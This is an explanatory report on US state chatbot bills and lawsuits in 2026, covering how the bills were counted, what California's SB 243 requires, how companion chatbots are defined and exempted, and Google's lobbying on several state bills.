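# State chatbot bills and chatbot lawsuits in the United States in 2026

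## What happened in early 2026, and what do the figures 78 and 58 count?

California's law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026. In the first weeks of the year, lawmakers in 27 US states filed 78 bills to regulate AI chatbots. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that follows AI legislation, published that count in February. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) repeated it in an article for company lawyers and added its own count of 58 federal lawsuits over chatbots.

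The 58 lawsuits are wiretap suits, in which website visitors claim that somebody recorded or read their chats without the consent the law requires. Most of the defendants are businesses with a chat window on their site, such as insurers and dental practices. The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, which helped produce the bills, are a separate and much smaller group.

### Chatbots and the laws of 2025

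Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) broadly defines an AI chatbot as a computer program that uses AI to generate human-like conversation. This includes general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which handle many tasks, from summarizing a document to writing code. It also includes companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, which can hold a continuing, human-like relationship with a user, for instance by remembering what the user said last week and asking about it. Most of the wiretap suits involve a third kind, the customer-service chatbots on the websites of shops and clinics.

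People also confide in general-purpose assistants, so the line between an assistant and a companion is blurry, and each state draws it differently. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites Pew Research Center surveys which found that about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, and that 14% of adults use them for companionship or emotional support.

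Most chatbot laws impose duties on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users. Plaintiffs in the wiretap suits sue the deployer, a business that puts a chatbot, often built by another company, on its own website.

Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of the bills by a Washington think tank. The summaries below mostly follow MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026):

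- **California (SB 243):** operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is not human, keep a crisis protocol (a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm) and take extra steps for minors.
- **New York (S 3008):** operators of companion chatbots must have a crisis protocol and must remind every user, adults included, at the start of a chat and at least every three hours that the companion is not human.
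- **New Hampshire (HB 143):** online services, AI chat programs among them, may not intentionally encourage a child toward imminent sexual conduct, drug or alcohol use, self-harm, suicide or violence.
- **Utah (HB 452):** mental health chatbots may operate if they disclose that they are not human, label advertisements and do not sell or share users' personal information.
- **Maine (LD 1727):** businesses must tell consumers that they are dealing with a machine if a reasonable consumer would take it for a person.

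This short list depends on what counts as a chatbot law. Illinois and Nevada also passed laws in 2025 that keep AI from practising therapy, but the Future of Privacy Forum leaves them out because those laws do not define chatbots. California has had a narrower disclosure law since 2019, for bots that deceive people to make a sale or sway an election.

### Why other counts run from 51 to more than 100

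State legislatures do much of their work early in the year, so many new bills in January are normal, but the focus on chatbots was new in 2026. Thirty-eight legislatures were in session by February 1, and 46 of the 50 would meet at some point in the year, according to *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The four that would not meet were Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas. Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* ranked chatbots as the top category of state AI legislation for 2026, although at the start of February Troutman Pepper Locke was still tracking more bills on pricing (62) than on chatbots (51).

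Many sponsors worked from existing text. JCOTS names seven states whose proposals followed California's SB 243: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington. Three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay, had written a stricter model bill that would treat chatbots as products and set rules for liability. Bloomberg Government reported that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions by early February and that the groups were talking to legislators in eight other states.

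The total covers a wide variety of chatbot bills, roughly half of which dealt with companion chatbots. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the contents of state and federal bills into six groups: disclosure, age checks and limits on minors' access, harmful content, services that need a professional license, data protection, and liability. A Virginia bill would have barred chatbots from a long list of licensed work, including landscape architecture. A Tennessee bill would have made it a felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide.

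So people who counted the bills got different answers. Troutman Pepper Locke counted 51 on February 1. On February 5, a director at the Future of Privacy Forum told Bloomberg Government that the group was tracking about 70. Miller (2026), in *US state legislatures have common target this year* for the news service MLex, found more than 100 in at least 35 legislatures on February 13. The Transparency Coalition found 78 in 27 states, also in February. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum counted 98 in 34 states, plus three federal proposals.

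The totals differ partly because legislators kept filing bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's own total grew by about 28 between early February and March. But MLex had more bills in mid-February than the Future of Privacy Forum had in March, so the trackers must also differ in what they count. Troutman Pepper Locke says its 51 is too low as a total because it lists bills that cover several subjects under other headings. Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" regulates chatbots but is not among the 51.

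About 130 AI bills of all kinds carried over from 2025 into the 2026 sessions, so trackers also have to decide whether to include older bills in their 2026 counts. Stateside's *AI Chatbot Legislation Across the States* (2026) combines both years and lists measures in more than 35 states and Puerto Rico, including 19 in New York. Legislators also often file the same proposal in both chambers, as they did in Washington with SB 5984 and HB 2225, and trackers can count such a pair as one bill or two. Other lists are narrow on purpose. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, follow bills that have begun to pass legislative chambers, and Public Citizen, in *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, follows only bills that protect minors.

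The 78 is therefore a fair count of the bills at one point in February, under one group's rules. Baker Botts repeats it without explaining which bills it includes. The figure of 98 bills in 34 states is a better measure of the total. JCOTS still gave nearly the same numbers in August, around 100 bills in 34 states, but the two counts are so close that they may rest on the same tracking.

Democrats introduced 53% of the 98 bills (about 52) and Republicans 46% (about 45). Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that legislators may have seen chatbots as a safe subject while the White House was discouraging state AI laws. These percentages cover introduced bills, which can still fail in committee whichever party sponsors them.

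### From filing to effective date

Most bills never become law. A legislator files (or "introduces") a bill. A committee holds hearings, may rewrite the text, and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. If the chamber passes the bill, it "crosses over" to the other chamber and goes through much the same steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. Both chambers must agree on a single text before the governor signs or vetoes it. A signed bill becomes law, but people don't have to comply until its effective date.

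Oregon's SB 1546, a companion chatbot bill, moved quickly from committee to signature. A Senate committee approved it 4 to 1 on February 12. It won final passage in the first week of March (Settra, 2026, *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026*), and the governor signed it that month. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind Oregon's operators.

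SB 1546 also contains a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the law instead of waiting for the state to enforce it. That person can claim statutory damages of $1,000 per violation, a sum that the law fixes and the defendant owes even if nobody can prove the size of the loss. Most of the proposals leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Companies' lawyers look for this difference early because private suits can come from anyone and in large numbers.

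Bills can stop at any stage before becoming law. By mid-February, chatbot bills in Virginia and Washington had passed their first chamber, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Three weeks later, the firm reported that Virginia's had been delayed until 2027 and that Utah's chatbot bill had failed. Arizona's HB 2311 passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it.

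Even specialists can mistake a bill that has passed one chamber for a law. Baker Botts called Tennessee the first state to "enact" a standalone ban on AI systems that pose as mental health professionals, when only the state's Senate had passed the bill. The bill later became law, effective July 1. JCOTS found that governors had signed 16 of the roughly 100 chatbot bills by the end of July. By September, twelve states had laws specifically on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

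### The 58 lawsuits

Baker Botts compiled 284 legal matters against deployers of all kinds of AI from federal court dockets, litigation trackers and government enforcement databases. The 58 chatbot wiretap suits make up about a fifth of that set. The firm gives yearly figures only for 2021 (2 matters) and 2025 (30 matters). So 2025 accounts for slightly more than half of the 58, which leaves 28 for all other years combined. This is consistent with the firm's statement that 2025 brought more new matters than the previous four years combined.

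In the main text, the 284 matters run from 2020 to 2025, but in the notes they run from January 2020 to February 2026. If the notes are right, some of the 28 may date from the first weeks of 2026, and the years before 2025 had even fewer matters than it appears. The total of 58 is the same either way.

Baker Botts describes chatbot wiretap claims as the fastest-growing kind of AI litigation against deployers, ahead of claims of algorithmic discrimination. The fifteenfold rise starts from only two cases, so the 30 new suits in one year are more informative than the ratio. The true number of such suits is probably higher than 58, because a count of federal suits leaves out those in state courts. The article also advises companies on how to avoid such suits, which is work that law firms sell. The trend has held up since. In October, Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside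 the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, reported that plaintiffs were still bringing wiretap claims, now also over voice agents and AI tools that take notes in meetings.

The set covers only deployers, so it leaves out the better-known suits against companies that make companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 of those suits in March 2026. Parents had brought most of them over children who killed themselves or attempted self-harm after talking with a chatbot. By these figures, wiretap suits outnumbered injury suits by more than four to one, although the counts come from different groups using different methods.

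The 13 suits had far more influence on the bills. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the proposals closely mirrored the complaints in the injury cases and in states' own suits, which were about missing age checks or parental controls and designs that make users emotionally dependent. Some bills also limit what companies may do with chat logs, which is closer to the wiretap plaintiffs' concern. But the bills mainly regulate what a chatbot tells people. Baker Botts points out that a business can comply with every disclosure rule in California's SB 243 and still face a wiretap suit over what its chatbot collects from users.

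A lawsuit is an accusation, so a count of lawsuits does not show how many defendants broke the law. A civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's version of the facts and lists the laws the defendant allegedly broke. In a class action, one or a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, so even a modest sum per violation can add up to a very large claim. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the alleged conduct, even if it happened, would not break the law. A judge who denies that motion has not found that the claims are true. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. After that, either side can ask for judgment without a trial.

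Few civil suits reach a jury, because the parties settle or a judge ends the case first. Bloomberg Government reported, for example, that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026. A settlement leaves the legal question open for the next plaintiff. Baker Botts does not break down its count of 58 by outcome, so the figure includes suits at any stage, whether strong or weak.

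## What does California's SB 243 require?

SB 243 was one of the first state laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators owe some duties to every user and a few more to users they know are minors, and they must send the state an annual report starting in 2027. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants.

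### Duties toward every user

An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking it was. The test depends on what an ordinary, sensible person would believe, so a lonely user who becomes convinced that the chatbot is a real person might not be owed a notice if most people could tell that it was a machine. Levi, McTigue and Slawe, in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law*, point out that SB 243 does not explain how to apply the test, and suggest that companies give the notice anyway because of the risk of lawsuits. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, but unlike New York's law, SB 243 sets no schedule for repeating it to adults.

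Under SB 243, a chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a crisis protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses such thoughts, the protocol must at least produce a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator therefore needs some way to recognize messages that express them. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

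SB 243 leaves most of the rest to the operator. It does not require the operator to end the conversation, bring in a human or alert a parent. It is also unclear whether an operator violates the law when it has a protocol but the protocol fails. If the software misses one suicidal message and no referral appears, the operator could argue that it did "maintain" a protocol, as the law requires. The user's lawyer could answer that the law requires a protocol that delivers referrals, and that this one did not.

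Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The warning must appear wherever people use the service, whether in an app or a browser. Every user should see it, so operators don't need to know anyone's age to provide it, and it doesn't have to explain the risks.

### The annual report

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing them. The first reports will cover referrals made in 2026, so operators should already be counting them.

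The office will post the data online. The reports may contain only the three listed items and must not identify users. This protects privacy, but it will make the numbers hard to interpret. An operator that reports 50,000 referrals might have many users in distress, very sensitive detection software or a lot of users, and the report will not include the number of users.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The law puts this requirement in its section on reports but gives it no start date of its own, so it may already apply.

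### Duties toward known minors

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it has three more duties. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI, even if nobody would mistake the chatbot for a human. During continuing interactions, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material.

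The duty on sexual material covers only images of sexually explicit conduct and direct statements that the minor should engage in such conduct. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the term "sexually explicit conduct", which comes from federal child exploitation law, includes intercourse, masturbation, sexual abuse and explicit display of the genitals. A written sexual role-play with no images seems to be allowed as long as the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything sexual in real life. The law requires only reasonable measures, so an operator that took them could comply even if an explicit image got through.

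The bigger gap is that SB 243 does not define "knows" or require operators to ask for anyone's age. A 13-year-old who enters a false birth year will probably get none of the three protections, though the duties toward all users still apply.

A harder case is a child who reveals their age incidentally, for instance by mentioning eighth-grade homework. The operator has that message on its servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, where the operator was aware of the user's age, from constructive knowledge, where it should have worked out the age from the information it had. The word "knows" fits actual knowledge more naturally, but a court could be persuaded that an operator knew enough if its software had already labelled the user a likely teenager.

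Under a separate California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems and app stores send app developers a signal with the user's age bracket. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that a developer who receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. This would help identify children who use an app on a phone that a parent set up correctly, but it would do less for a child who only uses the chatbot in a web browser, where there may be no signal.

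Senator Stephen Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to tighten the law in 2026 with another bill, SB 300. It would have removed the words "reasonable measures", so that operators had to prevent the sexual material outright, and it would have covered text as well as images. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill because it would hold operators to constructive knowledge. The official summary at the top of the bill, which the legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 300* (2026), also described it this way. But the text that would have become law required "actual knowledge", which is arguably no stricter than "knows" and may be weaker. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, but it stalled in the Assembly in August.

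A stricter act that the governor signed in September repeals these three duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027, although most of its own duties start six months later (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

### How the bill became narrower

Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and earlier versions went further than the final law. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July. That version would have required chatbots to tell users of any age that they were artificial, before each conversation and again every three hours. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps against designs that emotionally manipulate users to keep them chatting.

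By September 4, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature, the bill required the general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, and the extra duties applied only to known minors. The final law omits the limits on manipulative design and the requirement for outside audits. The legislature adopted the bill on September 11, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California State Legislature adopted Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13.

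Newsom at the same time vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared this would amount to a ban for minors and pointed to SB 243 as the better starting point. But his veto message made SB 243 sound stronger than it is. He wrote that it requires operators to give disclosures to "minors" and to "prevent" sexually explicit material, without mentioning that the operator has to know the user's age or that reasonable measures are enough.

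### What an injured person can recover

People can sue under SB 243 if a violation causes them an "injury in fact", meaning a real harm. A user who sees that a required notice is missing, but is no worse off for it, has no claim. Those who win can get at least $1,000 per violation. An article in Innovation & Tech Today incorrectly states that users can sue without showing actual harm and that $1,000 per violation is the maximum.

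The law sets no minimum severity for the injury, so courts will have to decide whether, for example, a few weeks of lost sleep is enough. The right to sue belongs to "a person" rather than "a user", so a parent might be able to sue over their own injury as well as on a child's behalf.

A plaintiff who wins can get an injunction (a court order to stop or change something), reasonable legal fees, and damages equal to the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The legal fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000.

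Suppose that an operator knows a user is 15, but its break reminder is broken. The user has 20 sessions of four hours each, so one reminder is due in every session, and none appears. The user loses sleep, sees a doctor and can prove that the missing reminders caused a loss of $400. Since $400 is less than the statutory minimum, the damages depend on the number of violations:

- **If each session is a violation:** 20 × $1,000 = $20,000.
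- **If the broken reminder is one violation:** 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

If the proven loss were $30,000, the user would get $30,000 either way.

The law never defines "violation", so it does not settle which count is right. The argument for $20,000 is that the reminder is due at least every three hours, so each missed reminder is a new violation. But the law requires operators to provide the reminder "by default", which sounds like a single setting, and leaving one setting broken could be a single violation. Innovation & Tech Today suggests other possible units, such as each chatbot or each visit to a site.

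An early version of Adam's Law, which Padilla also wrote, had a clearer rule that made each missed AI notice to a child a "discrete violation", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. An operator's lawyer could argue that SB 243 lacks such a clause because legislators did not want that result, but this is weak evidence because a 2026 draft shows little about what legislators meant in 2025. The final text of Adam's Law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), drops the clause and sets the state's penalties per affected child for each violation.

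If 10,000 minors in the same position brought a class action and could all show an injury, the operator would owe $10 million under one way of counting violations and $200 million under the other. Proving that many injuries would be difficult, which may protect operators more than any argument about what "violation" means.

### Criticisms and replies

Companies' lawyers complain that the law does not specify how to detect suicidal thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that SB 243 defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". Operators therefore have to decide which phrases count as suicidal ideation and which methods are good enough. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd (2026), in *SB 243*, advise companies to document the evidence behind their protocol.

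The vague wording is defensible, because a method written into law in 2025 could soon be out of date, and what works for a small role-play app may not suit a general-purpose assistant. But an operator that misjudges what the law requires may only find out in court. Any detection method also reduces users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. The ban on personal information in the annual reports does not prevent this, because it applies only to what operators send to the state.

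Child safety advocates criticize the knowledge standard. The pediatricians argued that operators should not escape responsibility just because they lack direct confirmation of a user's age. But a tougher standard might lead operators to check everyone's age, which could mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults. Still, the current wording gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are, which is odd in a law meant to protect children.

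TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 300 partly because of the private right of action. They argued that if operators had to prevent all sexually explicit material, a single failure could make a company liable however careful it had been. They also thought it was too early to amend a law that nobody had yet seen in operation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis that if the change really would expose companies to so much liability, that raises serious questions about whether the products are safe for minors. This is a fair point about products that fail often, but it doesn't really answer the industry's example of a careful company with one failure.

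SB 243 also has no civil penalties, as Lisson and colleagues note. The Office of Suicide Prevention can collect and publish reports, but the law doesn't let it fine operators or order changes. Enforcement therefore depends on injured people being willing to sue, and some violations will never produce a plaintiff. For example, an operator that fails to publish its protocol breaks the law, but it is hard to see who could prove that the failure injured them.

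SB 243 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, and California uses those laws against chatbot companies. In November 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such lawsuits help with serious harms, but a prosecutor is unlikely to bring one over a minor violation such as a missing break reminder.

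### The first known lawsuit

In the same objections to SB 300, which the Assembly committee published for a hearing on July 1, 2026, the industry groups said that SB 243 had not yet been "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". Five months later, no court was known to have ruled under the law, but at least one lawsuit appears to rely on it. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026), published on December 5, describes a mother's suit in Los Angeles County Superior Court against Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the company behind the chatbot PolyBuzz. She alleges that her nine-year-old daughter downloaded PolyBuzz through a YouTube ad and that the chatbot then drew the girl into sexually explicit conversations. The suit claims negligence, product liability and violations of California's new chatbot law.

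If the claim under SB 243 goes forward, it could test several of the law's weak points. The mother may have to show that the operator knew her daughter was a minor. If the conversations were only in text, she may also have to show that the chatbot directly told the girl to engage in sexual conduct. If she also brings this claim against Google, the court would have to decide whether running an ad for a chatbot makes a company its operator.

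## Which chatbots do the laws cover, and who sought the exemptions?

A chatbot law applies to a company only if its product meets the law's definition of a chatbot. That definition matters more when the law's requirements are stricter. California's SB 243 requires covered companies to give notices and keep a crisis protocol, while the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require the companies it covers to bar everyone under 18.

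*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts state and federal proposals into eleven types of definition. Five are for chatbots in general, three for companion chatbots and three for mental health chatbots. The three companion definitions depend on what the chatbot can do, how it behaves, or what its maker intended.

### Capability, behavior and intent

California's SB 243 defines a chatbot by what it can do. The law covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The California Legislature added that a chatbot can meet those needs "including by" having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It is unclear whether a chatbot must have both or whether these are only examples. *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, a page by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, points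 out that once a chatbot falls outside the exemptions, its purpose does not decide whether the law covers it.

New York's definition rests on behavior. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an "AI companion" simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the chat and keep the user engaged;
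- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt;
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins the three with "and," so a chatbot must do all of them to count as an AI companion. The Future of Privacy Forum considers California's definition slightly broader because it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions. The label "behavior" is only approximate, because New York's text covers systems "designed to simulate" a relationship. A company could therefore also argue about what it meant to build.

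The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, covered human-like chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, therapy or other personal and emotional exchanges. Coverage therefore depended on the company's intent. Gluck and Fryc describe this group of bills as covering products that a company designed or marketed for relationships. The federal text mentioned only design, but an advertisement promising "a friend who never judges" would be good evidence of that intent. Without such an advertisement, intent is hard for outsiders to prove, because the best evidence is in the company's documents.

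That version is out of date because the Judiciary Committee reported replacement text to the full Senate in May 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). The new text covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is showing lasting affection for the user or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is presenting a persistent character and holding itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". Because the new text omits the word "designed", the bill is now closer to New York's approach than to the intent group in which Gluck and Fryc placed it in February.

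Congress has not agreed on a definition either. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) notes that the related House bill defines AI companions differently, and that another House bill, the CHAT Act, would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapy.

Wording similar to New York's has become common among the states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that the laws in place by mid-year generally describe a system that simulates an ongoing relationship, remembers the user and keeps discussing their personal life. Only some of the definitions also require that the system ask unprompted emotional questions. A state can also borrow its duties from one model and its definition from another. Many of the duties in Washington's HB 2225 resemble those in SB 243,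 but Gluck and Fryc group its definition with New York's.

### Five products under the three definitions

The table applies these definitions to five products. The answers follow from the wording alone, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Product | California (capability) | New York (behavior) | GUARD Act, 2025 text (intent) | GUARD Act, May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play companion app | Yes | Yes, if it asks emotional questions unprompted | Yes | Yes |
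| ChatGPT used as a confidant | Probably | Probably not | Unclear | Possibly |
| Shop's customer-service bot | No, if it does nothing else | No, if it does nothing else | Probably not | Probably not |
| Homework tutor | Depends on how sociable it is | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, if it plays a character |
| Talking toy with AI | Probably | Depends on its memory and questions | Probably | Probably |

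**The role-play app** is the easy case, and the one most legislators had in mind. Character.AI, the best-known example, had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. But New York's law might not cover every such app. If a character remembers the user and talks for hours about their divorce but never brings up feelings first, one of the law's three elements is missing, so the operator could argue that it needs no crisis protocol. An operator could even switch off the unprompted questions to escape the law. Users might be better off without those questions, but they would also lose the hotline referral.

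The definitions differ most over ChatGPT used as a confidant. The Congressional Research Service notes that general-purpose assistants can recall earlier questions and tailor their answers, and that many don't avoid emotional or intimate conversations. These assistants therefore seem capable of meeting social needs. California's test also applies to the product rather than the user, so if ChatGPT is a companion chatbot for someone who is lonely, it is also one for an accountant who only asks about spreadsheets.

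New York's test is harder to meet. For example, if a user writes about a funeral and ChatGPT asks how they are coping, the question is arguably part of a direct response. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies.

Under the original GUARD Act, OpenAI could have argued that it did not design ChatGPT for friendship. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any system that gives human-like responses, including ChatGPT and search-engine summaries. The May text is narrower overall, but it may fit emotional conversations with ChatGPT better. A user who describes a breakup makes an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply could count as engaging with it. OpenAI would then have to argue that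 the exchange did not simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction.

Both states exempt customer-service bots like the shop's by name. The GUARD Act does not. It excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, but a shop bot built on a large language model may well answer a question about French history unless the shop blocks it. That would make it an "artificial intelligence chatbot" under the bill, though not necessarily an "AI companion". The shop would have to tell customers at the start of each conversation that the bot is not human, but would not have to check their ages.

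EFF still worries that the May text could cover customer service bots as AI companions, because companies train them to notice frustration and respond with empathy. The wording does allow this reading, since it sets no minimum length for an "emotional interaction". But a short chat about a refund is very different from the grooming and manipulation that prompted the bill.

**The homework tutor** has no exemption by name in California or New York. A program that only marks algebra falls outside California's definition because it cannot meet anyone's social needs. A tutor with a name, a memory of the student's progress and a habit of asking about their day comes closer to that definition, and New York's could also cover it if it often asks how things are at home. Under the May text of the GUARD Act, a cartoon character that teaches fractions might count as a persistent fictional character,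 though it would also have to simulate a relationship. A mistake about coverage would be serious here, because the tutor's maker would have to shut out its own students.

Whether **a talking toy** is covered depends on the technology inside it. A doll with twelve recorded phrases falls outside all the definitions because its responses never adapt, but a bear that runs on a language model may be covered. California exempts some voice-activated devices, such as smart speakers, but only if they do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to elicit emotional responses, so a bear that calls a child its best friend would not qualify. New York has no exemption for devices, but its definition would probably not cover a bear that forgets everything when the child turns it off. The GUARD Act covers a "software application", and a toy maker might argue that a bear is not one, although the program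 inside it probably is.

Gluck and Fryc describe bills in Utah and Nebraska that would cover only chatbots with at least a million monthly users, among other conditions, so a new toy or a small companion app could be exempt no matter how intimate it was. Some mental health bills would cover systems that imitate a therapist and lead users to reasonably believe they are getting treatment. This definition could include a chatbot that users confide in, even if it wasn't built for therapy.

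### The usual exemptions

Most of the state laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship. MultiState's list of exempt systems includes customer service and shopping tools, business productivity and research applications, internal company systems, developer tools, virtual assistants, and AI features inside video games or other software. Without these exemptions, a broad definition could require a parcel-tracking program to have a suicide protocol.

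One chatbot can have several purposes, which makes the exemptions hard to apply. An airline's bot might rebook a passenger's flight, learn that she is travelling to her brother's funeral, and talk with her about him for half an hour. California exempts bots that businesses use "only" for customer service, and New York exempts those used "solely" for it. Under a strict reading, one such conversation could end the exemption, but the law would apply only if the bot also met the main definition. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many proposals leave the issue open, for instance by not saying whether a system's primary purpose decides if it is exempt.

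A "primary purpose" test would not cover the airline, but it might also not cover the maker of a general-purpose assistant that millions of people treat as a friend, as long as most users ask it for recipes and code. The word "only" therefore puts the risk on businesses with a harmless bot, while "primarily" shifts it to the minority of users who become attached to a product sold for another purpose.

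SB 243 exempts a video game character only if it talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A game studio can test for this before release. A studio cannot avoid the law just by calling its companion chatbot a game.

California added this exemption and the one for smart speakers while SB 243 was moving through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters because of these changes and the removal of outside audits. Shortly before the final votes, LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reported that tech groups favored SB 243 over the broader AB 1064.

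The most disputed exemption in 2026 was for embedded chatbots, those built into another product. It appears mainly in bills on "conversational AI services", which cover chatbots open to the general public, whether or not they are companion chatbots, and then list many exclusions. Gluck and Fryc place Hawaii's SB 3001, Nebraska's LB 1185 and Arizona's HB 2311 in this group. An embedded chatbot could be a button that summarizes a document or an open-ended chatbot inside a social media app that teenagers use every day.

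### Google's part in the state bills

In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six bills that closely resembled Oregon's SB 1546. They were Colorado's HB 1263, Georgia's SB 540, Idaho's SB 1297 and the three bills from Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. The publication found three main differences from Oregon's text:

- **Embedded chatbots:** every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could free companies such as Meta and Google from complying for some popular products.
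- **Lawsuits:** the bills limited who could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Oregon lets injured people sue.
- **Minors:** the bills defined narrowly when the extra rules for children applied. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and Arizona's protected only "an account holder who is a minor", which could leave out a child who never registers.

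Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Transformer took the similar wording as a sign of some coordination, but it did not establish who wrote the shared text. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

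The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* lists Google among the supporters of SB 3001, along with the state's Department of Education and three individuals. Google's written requests are in the file for a February 10 Senate hearing. The file opens with *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

In that file, Google praised the bill for requiring safeguards against sexual material and romantic personas for minors, and for banning points and similar rewards that encourage children to keep chatting. It also asked for changes, including the removal of a phrase that extended the definition to AI "integrated into" other platforms and applications. Google said the law should not cover features such as place suggestions from generative AI in Google Maps, or Gemini's summaries of long documents in Google Docs.

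These features are harmless, but removing the phrase would affect more than maps and summaries. Google's change did not distinguish between embedded tools that can hold an open-ended conversation and those that cannot. A narrower exemption could have covered only those that cannot, much as California treats video games.

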